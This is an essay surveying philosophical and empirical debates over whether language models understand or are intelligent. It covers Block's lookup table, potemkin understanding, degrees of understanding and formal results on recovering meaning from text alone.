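The article asks us to judge people and machines in the same way. Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), objected that they are not equally black boxes (systems that we can judge only from outside). We do not fully know how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But people built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing that the known mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour.

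Vannacci is right that what we know about a model can affect what we can conclude from its answers. Passing an exam, for instance, is less impressive if we know the exam was in the model's training data. But "it predicts tokens" explains very little about how a model gets a particular answer, since it is equally true of a model that has stored "Austin" and one that works it out. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that people have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

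Vannacci's test would also rule out intelligence in anything we understood well enough. If neuroscientists eventually explained everything a person says by the activity of her brain cells, she would still be intelligent. What she says can be explained both by her brain cells and by her intelligence, and a language model's output could likewise be explained both in terms of tokens and in terms of intelligence. Vannacci could answer that people are intelligent by definition, because we formed the concept from them, whereas we need evidence that a machine is. That would justify asking for more evidence about machines, but not for evidence that their mechanism fails to explain what they do.

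Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a different objection. Engineers build language models to produce text that resembles human writing. If we then treat that resemblance as evidence of thought, we are judging the system by the same test we used to build it, which is circular.

This is a strong objection to using the Turing test, because judges in that test look for exactly what pretraining rewards. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where text has to be right, not just look right. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or does not, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks many uses of language are different, since a model can produce consoling words for a lonely person but cannot be with them. That may well be true, but a person who lacked warmth could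 still be very intelligent, so the example counts more against some uses of models than against their intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly. Chen and colleagues can reply that the pigeons had one skill and no breadth. They would find it harder to dismiss a comparison of how people and models rate news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people held back and the models tended to answer confidently. The matching ratings alone would not have revealed this difference.

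Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue from economics, citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues regard profit and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument here, since a new employee can be intelligent for months before a firm learns how to use her abilities.

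### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

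The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this argument against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous. If a lookup table could do every task that involves typed questions and answers, he argued, intelligence cannot consist of doing those tasks. He added that treating people and machines differently is not a bias. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she learns that the shop also sells convincing plastic fruit. Similarly, when a person answers well, we already know that she has a human brain and is not reading the answers from a phone.

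A common reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose that only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. A 100-word conversation, which takes less than a minute, then has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom for each version would need the atoms of about 10²⁰ universes.

Maudlin says that the size of the table is irrelevant because the argument is about what is possible in principle. He is right if intelligence is defined as giving the right answers, since the table would then be intelligent. But Chen and colleagues mostly use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what could actually have produced the behaviour. A model with a trillion weights is too small to contain Block's table. The table's size therefore rules out one unintelligent explanation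 for the model's sensible replies in thousands of conversations that nobody has had before, and the model must be calculating those replies from something far more compact.

It does not rule out others that are also compact, such as a calculator's fixed procedure or a large collection of shortcuts. Maudlin goes further, saying language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. But they are proof of this only if they are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

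### Potemkin understanding

Maudlin's point about background knowledge also applies to exams. We trust an exam because of what we know about the people who take it, and that knowledge may not carry over to models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) defined this problem and tried to measure it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly fronts with nothing behind them.

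A haiku is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An exam can test whether someone understands haikus without including every possible one, because people misunderstand them in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one question about the definition is enough to reveal her misunderstanding.

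Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. For example, it might define a haiku correctly and then accept poems with eight syllables in the middle line. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a test that is reliable for people is not reliable for models.

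To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. On average, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The reported rate for this last task is 55% because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 100%.

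In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake would be very unlikely to make it.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and later to judge which it was. The later judgment contradicted the first answer about a third of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for the reasoning model o3-mini. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades were wrong in 31% of cases. The researchers double this figure too, and call the result, 62%, a lower bound on potemkin understanding.

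The individual examples are more convincing than the averages. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorise a definition of iambic pentameter without being able to write a line of it. The researchers give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they do not report how often people fail the same tasks, so we cannot tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models. For the psychology questions, experts judged whether posts from the online forum "Am I Overreacting" showed particular biases, and a model that disagreed with them may still have understood the bias.

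In the self-grading test, the researchers also asked models for slightly wrong answers, to check that they did not simply approve everything. A model that accidentally wrote a right answer and then correctly graded it as right would apparently be counted as misunderstanding the concept. The two self-tests also rank models differently. o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4o about its own examples but worse at grading its own answers. Its error rate on grading, after doubling, was 66%, against 46% for GPT-4o. The two tests are therefore unlikely to both be good measures of how well a model understands its concepts.

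All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be much lower now, but the study's main argument does not depend on them. Chen and colleagues want to hold people and machines to the same standard, and Mancoridis and colleagues show why giving both the same exam may not achieve this. When a student defines a concept, we assume she can probably use it because other students who gave that answer could. We need a similar record for models before we can assume the same of them.

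This is still compatible with judging models by what they do. Mancoridis and colleagues found the failures by giving the models more tasks, not by examining their internal activity. Chen and colleagues also ask for evidence from many kinds of task, and their case would be stronger if that evidence included how reliably a model uses the concepts it explains, compared with people who take the same test.

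## The view that understanding comes in kinds and degrees

GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it, so it seems wrong to say simply that it understood the scheme or that it didn't. Some researchers think the yes-or-no question is flawed because understanding has several kinds or comes in degrees, and a model can have a lot of one kind and very little of another.

### The 2022 survey

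The yes-or-no question divides specialists. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022 whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. For models also trained on other data, such as images, 67% agreed.

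The survey had 480 respondents, but the published results cover only the 327 who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of all such researchers. Mitchell and Krakauer mistakenly give the 51% as a share of all 480. Americans made up 58% of the 327, compared with 35% of the members of the main professional association. They were also about twice as likely to agree as Europeans (61% against 31%), so a more representative sample might have given a different overall percentage.

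The statement is about what a model could do in principle, so someone could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release, which makes it a poor guide to what researchers believe now. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should adopt, so some of them may have disagreed only about what the word means.

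### Statistical models and compact concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer distinguish understanding through statistical correlations from understanding through concepts, which they define as mental models of things and events that include what causes what. They argue that human understanding tends to become more compact over time. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Someone who knows Newton's law can also work out how the planets would move if the Sun were twice as heavy. A huge table of past positions might predict the real planets just as well, but it would be no help with that question.

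On this account, language models learn an enormous number of correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that this may be a new, nonhuman mode of understanding rather than a poor substitute for concepts, and compare it with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems that require a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where little is known but the causes are clear. This would explain how a model could know more medicine than most doctors and still be confused by a simple device that nobody has written about.

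Mitchell still thinks that people and models work very differently. She told WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026 that people do predict words, but that much more goes on in their brains. She also described a chatbot's later training as more next-word prediction, but that description leaves out the reinforcement learning that reasoning models go through. A system that starts by learning correlations may end up learning more than correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether models form something like human concepts.

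### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides the ability to use language into two parts. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers know that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

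If a model can be good at language without being good at reasoning, we can't safely infer intelligence from fluent language, as critics who speak of "stochastic parrots" also warn. We also can't safely conclude from a model's failure at arithmetic that the model tells us nothing about language.

The human brain processes language separately from some other kinds of thinking. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about causes.

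Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language. A sceptic about language models needs evidence of the reverse, that fluent language can exist without much thought. Semantic dementia is a closer comparison, because people with it can still speak but have trouble with general knowledge, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures. However, they learned to speak before they became ill, so this does not show that anyone could learn a language without such knowledge. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) similarly objects that separate mechanisms in the brain do not imply that language and thought develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues accept that language helps thought to develop, and that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text.

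The models of the time fitted the distinction well. One model, trained on roughly as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on a grammar test, close to the human score of 89%. GPT-3, trained on far more, could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models could recognise the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but often failed to infer that if the syntax improves, so does the semantics.

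The gap is now much smaller in mathematics, where reasoning models such as Olmo 3 do well even on hard competition problems. Much of the recent progress has come from training other than word prediction, which partly supports Mahowald and colleagues' view that word prediction was enough for formal competence but probably not for functional competence. The gap may remain wider in tasks where no program can check the answer, such as judging how far to trust a news source. If so, "functional competence" is too broad a label for current models, and asking about each ability separately is more informative.

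Mahowald and colleagues also suggest that models may need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, like those people have. Developers could build the separation in, or it could arise during training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that if current models lack this separation, developers may need new architectures or training methods. But this follows only if a system needs separate mechanisms to use language well. The brain is just one example of a system that has them, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without them could, in theory, behave the same way.

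According to *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper that defends a pragmatic view of understanding, the distinction is useful whether or not we accept the evidence from the brain. The paper also compares the distinction to Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning. But Mahowald and colleagues include the meanings of words and their combinations in *formal* competence, because the brain's language network processes them. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form has no access to meaning. Bender and Koller could therefore agree that a model's grammar is excellent and still deny that it has everything Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence.

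### Models as cultural technologies

Another group of researchers thinks we should compare models with libraries rather than minds. We don't ask whether a library understands bees, even if it contains everything anyone knows about them. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, explains this view, which he shares with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They see models as cultural technologies that, like writing and print, help people pass on what others have found out.

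Farrell and Shalizi add that models are social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, which simplify something too complex for any one person to grasp. A price, for instance, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A model similarly condenses the formulas, conventions and stereotypes in human writing and lets people combine them in new ways.

If this view is right, models should be good at summarising and organising knowledge but poor at discovering new causes. Suppose a toy has two switches and a lamp, and in every record of its use the switches were either both on, with the lamp lit, or both off, with the lamp dark. Nobody could tell from these records which switch matters, but a child could find out in a few seconds by turning on one switch at a time. Farrell cites work by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik in which children did better than language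 models at discovering new causal relationships.

The example shows the problem with learning only from records, but an agent that can operate the switches can do the same experiment as the child. Farrell argues that models do not get feedback from the physical world that changes what they have learned. Reinforcement learning supplies some feedback of this kind, although mostly from mathematics and code. A new proof by a model would be weak evidence against the view, because mathematicians can often find proofs without observing anything. The evidence would be much stronger if a model planned a series of laboratory experiments and used the results to identify an unknown cause of a disease.

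The comparison with a library also has limits. A reader can find an answer in a library only if one of its books contains it, whereas models have followed the rules of invented languages that nobody had written in before. Defenders of the view can say that this is recombination, not discovery. But most human discoveries also combine existing ideas, so defenders need to say in advance which results would count as discoveries.

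### Levels of mechanism

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) define kinds of understanding by what happens inside a model. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels of understanding and illustrate them with other researchers' findings.

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
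|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | One internal pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. |
| State of the world | Concepts with facts about them, including facts that change | A model that has seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the pieces. |
| Principled | Many facts with the rule behind them | A small network memorises sums on a clock with 113 hours, then develops a method that also works for new sums. |

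The clock example shows that a statistical learner can arrive at the compact kind of solution that Mitchell and Krakauer associate with people, at least on a small task. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 past a full turn. The network first stored a table of such answers, but training that penalised large weights led it to replace the table with a compact procedure.

But the example also raises a problem for the third level. Beckmann and Queloz attribute principled understanding to a model that *discovers* a procedure and uses it. If an engineer built the same procedure into a calculator, the calculator would give the same answers in the same way without having discovered anything. Either the calculator also understands this kind of addition, or understanding depends partly on how a system got its procedure, and it isn't obvious which.

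Beckmann and Queloz also separate crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it work out a new principle on the spot. As a test of fluid understanding, they cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and they report that models usually do worse on it than people. That is less true now. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test. But some of that success could reflect crystallized understanding if the model had been trained on many similar puzzles.

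A single model can work at several levels at once. Beckmann and Queloz call it a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

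A model's better mechanisms do not always determine its output. Other researchers found a part of a model that handled the logical form of arguments correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one concluding that all apples are fruits. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can set aside their first reactions and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases, and that this is why we trust those who understand a subject. With a model, we may not be able to tell which mechanisms produced even a long record of success.

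### A pass mark for understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, take the opposite approach and define understanding entirely by answers. They point out that nobody simply "understands". People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore define a domain as a set of questions, with a probability of asking each one and a score from 0 to 1 for each possible answer. A score of 0 marks an answer as ridiculous. A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

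- its average score is at least a pass mark, such as 0.7;
- the probability of a ridiculous answer is below a very small limit, such as 0.001.

Suppose one student answers 75% of arithmetic questions correctly, for 1 point each, and says "I don't know" to the rest, for 0.1 each. Her average is 0.775, and she never gives a ridiculous answer, so she passes. Another student gets 95% right but gives ridiculous answers to the other 5%, such as that two and two make 900. His average is higher, but he fails. This fits how we judge people, because a few absurd answers can make us doubt that someone understood even the questions he got right.

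Checking the second condition takes many questions. A system that gives a ridiculous answer once in 1,000 questions has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 random questions without giving a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that explanations can reduce the number of questions needed, because a good explanation of one answer also answers many similar questions. A student who explains long multiplication has shown how she would multiply other numbers too. But this works only if the system uses the method it describes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when its internal activity showed a different method.

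In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that models understood only very narrow domains, such as the capitals of countries. This may be out of date for some subjects, but their definition lets anyone repeat the test. Its main weakness, shared by every purely behavioural definition, is that Block's imaginary lookup table would pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to say that the table understands, while Beckmann and Queloz would say that it does not, because it connects nothing.

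### Whether degrees avoid the question

One could object that this changes the subject, because people wanted to know whether models understand and instead get a list of things that "understand" might mean.

The objection fails for the question about process, because there a more detailed description is more informative than a yes or no. If we are told only that a model understands arithmetic, we do not know what to expect when the numbers get longer. We can predict that it will fail on long sums if we know that it has memorised short ones but has no general procedure.

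The objection is much stronger on the question about meaning. Someone who owns nothing has no wealth, even though wealth comes in degrees. Similarly, understanding could come in degrees and a text-only model could still have none, as Bender and Koller's argument implies. Mitchell and Krakauer include this possibility among their key questions when they ask whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in such systems. We cannot answer that question with a scale of understanding, because we must first decide whether a model belongs on the scale.

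Another difficulty, Moore warns, is that "sorta understands" can easily turn into "understands", and people may then expect a model to make the same kinds of mistakes a person would. A hospital considering a model for diagnosis would do better to ask which diseases it was tested on, how often it was right and how often it was absurdly wrong. If a salesperson adds that the model "understands medicine", the hospital may assume, without evidence from the test, that it can also handle cases the test left out.

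## Whether text contains enough to recover meaning

How much a text-only model can understand depends partly on how much text reveals about meaning. Bender and Koller predict that it reveals too little. Their opponents predict that text is full of clues, because people choose their words according to what they mean. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it far from obvious that such models alone could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

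Whether text contains enough clues depends on what the learner has to recover from it. The learner might have to work out whether two expressions have the same value, whether one sentence implies another, which things are alike, or which thing a word refers to. Theorists have proved results about the first two, and experimenters have compared models with people on the third. Reference is harder, because a learner could get the other three right without knowing what any word refers to.

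### Statements that two expressions are equal

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests. The assertions in these tests reveal something about what code means, because programmers usually write true ones. English sentences can also reveal meaning this way. For example, from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", we can learn that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

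To find the limits of this kind of evidence, Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with more of it than any text could provide. The learner can ask an always-correct oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must give each expression a label. A second program must then decide from the labels alone whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. If it always succeeds, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language.

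Suppose a language has two number words, "ba" for 1 and "ko" for 2, and a plus sign. The learner doesn't know what the words or the sign mean. It lists the expressions, shortest first, and labels each one with the list position of the first expression that has the same value.

| Position | Expression | First expression with the same value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ba | ba | 1 |
| 2 | ko | ko | 2 |
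| 3 | ba + ba | ko | 2 |
| 4 | ba + ko | ba + ko | 4 |
| 5 | ko + ba | ba + ko | 4 |
| 6 | ko + ko | ko + ko | 6 |

Two expressions get the same label exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends, because every expression matches itself. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every language with *strong transparency*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur.

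The learner now knows that "ba + ba" equals "ko", but not that "ba" means 1. If "ba" meant −1 and "ko" meant −2, the oracle would give all the same answers. The theorem is therefore a good reply to the claim that form carries no information about meaning, but Bender and Koller require more than emulation for understanding. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning requires identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding cannot understand meaning in any direct sense.

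Most languages are not strongly transparent. In the programming language Python, "x + 6" has the value 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3", and in English "she" refers to different people in different conversations. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be impossible for such languages. They describe a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program gives a number n and works out whether n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about 5, 100 and 1,000, and the result is "true" each time. M could be 1,001 or infinite. These two languages give different results for 2,000, but the learner has the same evidence for both and must produce the same labels, so it will be wrong about one of them. However many numbers the learner asks about, the same problem remains for larger ones.

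The proof is correct, but it is weak evidence that learners need grounding. A person who could run these programs without seeing M could not identify the language either, because she would learn from each run only whether n was less than M, which is the same information the learner gets from the oracle. Emulation also allows no mistakes, even for enormous numbers. If n never exceeded a million, the learner would need only about 20 questions, because each one could halve the range of possible values. Merrill and colleagues do not claim a proof about English, but they expect it to be at least as hard as code because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

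### Whether networks learn from such statements

A real model has no oracle and cannot choose what it reads. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks could still learn from statements of equality. They invented a strongly transparent language whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". They trained a network similar to a small GPT-2 on 819 million lines of it. Each line equated two sentences with the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", and none directly labelled a sentence as true.

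The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal states as input, to predict whether two new sentences had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time with the trained network's states and 50% of the time with an untrained network's. Without any probe, the trained network gave the correct value of a new sentence 97% of the time on average, so it had learned to evaluate logical sentences from text alone.

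Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that "not T" also reversed the meaning of some of the other Ts in a sentence. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. So dependence on context made the language harder to learn, as the theory suggests, but the network still learned a lot about it.

The probe worked only if the training text included lines stating that a sentence was equal to itself. Without these lines, its accuracy was about 50%. People rarely write that something is equal to itself, so success on this corpus does not show that ordinary text would be enough.

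Wu and colleagues also tested an English example. Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, but a woman who knows him only as a neighbour may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space. Swapping one description for the other after "wants to meet" can therefore make a true sentence false. Such a swap is safe after "speaks", because anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. The researchers put both kinds of clause in each sentence so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting "wants". The probe was right 50.4% of the time on the largest version of GPT-2 and 51.0% on the largest version of BERT, which is no better than guessing.

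This is evidence that those two models represented the distinction poorly, but not that text lacks the information. Both models are small by current standards, and a probe can miss information that a model has. Wu and colleagues also found that the models might be able to learn the distinction from further training with labelled examples.

### Entailment from what people choose to say

People rarely state that two expressions are equal, but what they choose to say next also contains information about meaning. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" might well add "One is orange", but is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first statement, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it.

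Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. They considered an ideal language model, one that assigns every text its exact probability, and asked whether those probabilities are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

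Their simplest case assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. She can say "I have no cats", "I have a cat" (true if she has at least one) or "I have two cats", or she can stop. She picks with equal probability from the true sentences and stopping, so she has three options if she has two cats and two options otherwise.

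Only a speaker with two cats can say "I have two cats" and then "I have a cat". The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. The probability that she says "I have two cats" twice is also 1/27. Merrill and colleagues prove that two such probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" also has a probability of 1/27. But speakers with either one or two cats can say "I have a cat" twice, so the probability of hearing it twice is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9), or 13/108, which is more than three times as high. The probabilities differ, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats", and someone could work this out without knowing what a cat is.

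Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. The more realistic version of the proof follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. A sentence becomes more probable if it gives the listener more information, and less probable if it takes more effort to say. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

P(*x*, then *y*) / P(*x*, then stop) = P(*y*, then *y*) / P(*y*, then stop).

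Each side compares saying *y* with saying nothing more. On the right, the speaker has already said *y*, so repeating it adds no information. If the left side has the same value, *y* also adds no information after *x*, because *x* already implies it. The authors later added a correction because the two sides can also be nearly equal when *x* and *y* almost contradict each other.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are perfect. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting good enough probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as in GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model may need far less text because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. But the formula depends on how likely people are to say the same thing twice. People seldom do,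 so a model can predict text well and still estimate that probability badly.

The proof also leaves out fiction, jokes, lies, and listeners who miss what someone says, all of which make meaning harder to recover. But it leaves out clues in real text too, such as definitions and explanations, which could make meaning easier to recover.

### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used MultiNLI and other existing collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities predicted entailment better than chance or a rule based on sentence length. But the relationship was the opposite of what the theory predicts, with entailed sentences tending to be more probable than others.

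To find out why, the researchers took six-sentence passages from several kinds of text and checked whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth. This happened in 0.24% of passages from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news articles. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would say something entailed at most about once in 100,000 sentences. People repeat themselves for emphasis and give details before drawing a conclusion. For example, one restaurant reviewer described watery oysters at length and then wrote, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

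These results support the idea that text contains information about entailment. On the four broad collections, models that predicted text better also tended to predict entailment better, as we would expect if learning about entailment helps a model predict text. But the results count against the particular theory of how to extract this information. The researchers used examples that people had labelled to find the right direction, and a learner with only text would not have such examples. The direction also varied, since the original formula worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". A model may still represent entailment in a way unrelated to this formula.

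Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a much more general result, which does not require speakers to behave as Grice thought. An ideal model's probabilities determine every relation of meaning between sentences, under the modest assumption that any difference in these relations changes the probability of some text. But the proof gives no method for finding the relations, and does not show that any computer could find them. It also covers only relations between sentences, not what their words refer to.

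### Colours, directions and the senses

Colour is a good subject for comparing models with people because psychologists have measured which colours look alike. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a standard three-dimensional map on which the distance between two colours matches how different they look. They also used data from 51 English speakers who had named 330 colour samples. They took the vectors for the 18 most common colour words from BERT and two other text-only models.

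They first checked whether the models and the map ranked pairs of colours in the same order of similarity. For example, both might put red closer to orange than to green. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the words appeared in sentences from the web, the best layer of BERT scored 0.26. Ignoring ties, BERT and the map agreed about 63% of the time on which of two pairs was more alike. The match was weak but statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

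Their second test gave much higher scores. They fitted a formula that predicts a sample's place on the colour map from its vector, then did the same with shuffled colours. With BERT's vectors, the share of the variation explained was about 0.75 higher for the real colours than for the shuffled ones. But most of this difference may come from how people named the colours. Each sample's vector was an average of the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each word. A sample that half the speakers called blue and half called green therefore got a vector halfway between the two. Even if the 18 words had arbitrary vectors, samples that people named alike would get similar averages. Shuffling the colours does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the samples and their names. Vectors made from simple counts of neighbouring words scored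 between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same test, so BERT added little.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, studied how much help a text-only model needs to connect its words to something new. They made small grids out of text characters, where the position of one special character represented a direction such as "left" or "north", and gave the models some labelled examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 could generalise from the examples even when the grids were rotated, but smaller models could not. A model could not succeed on the rotated grids just by using a memorised position for north.

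In the earlier compass example, the relations between the directions left four possibilities. One labelled example, such as "this way is north", would rule out three of them. Patel and Pavlick likewise suggest that text-only models may have learned enough structure for developers to ground them with little extra data.

They also tested colours, using examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes that computers use. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the right answer was among the model's top three guesses 36% of the time. The model did equally well when the researchers changed every pair but kept the relations between the colours the same. Memorised pairs would not have helped with the changed version, so the model must have used the relations. However, it failed in most cases, and both the codes and the grids were text. The experiment therefore shows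 that a model can attach its words to a new set of symbols, but not that it can attach them to anything it has seen.

Researchers have extended these comparisons beyond colour and direction. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations, and the models' answers correlated with people's in all six sets of judgments. Qihui Xu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. Their ratings were most alike on features that do not involve the senses or movement, such as emotional tone, less alike on sensory features, and least alike on how strongly people associate a word with actions of the hands, feet and other parts of the body.

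The two findings are compatible. People often write about which colours or notes are similar, but seldom about what their fingers do when they pick up a flower. Xu and colleagues' results therefore fit Browning and LeCun's view that language leaves out much of what people know. The results also count against the view that text contains a person's whole concept of a thing, but not against Piantadosi and Hill's claim that models can acquire part of it.

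A model that matches human judgments on one test may not match them on another. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* discusses a 2023 paper by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, who studied concepts of tools and of reptiles and amphibians. They found that people's concepts had a coherent structure and that language models' concepts did not. If a model's similarity judgments change with the way researchers ask for them, a single correlation with human judgments is weak evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

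### Whether text and image models converge

Text and photographs are both partly products of the same world, so models that learn from them separately might organise things in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that language models and image models seem to become more alike as they get larger. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models of many kinds are converging on a shared representation of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

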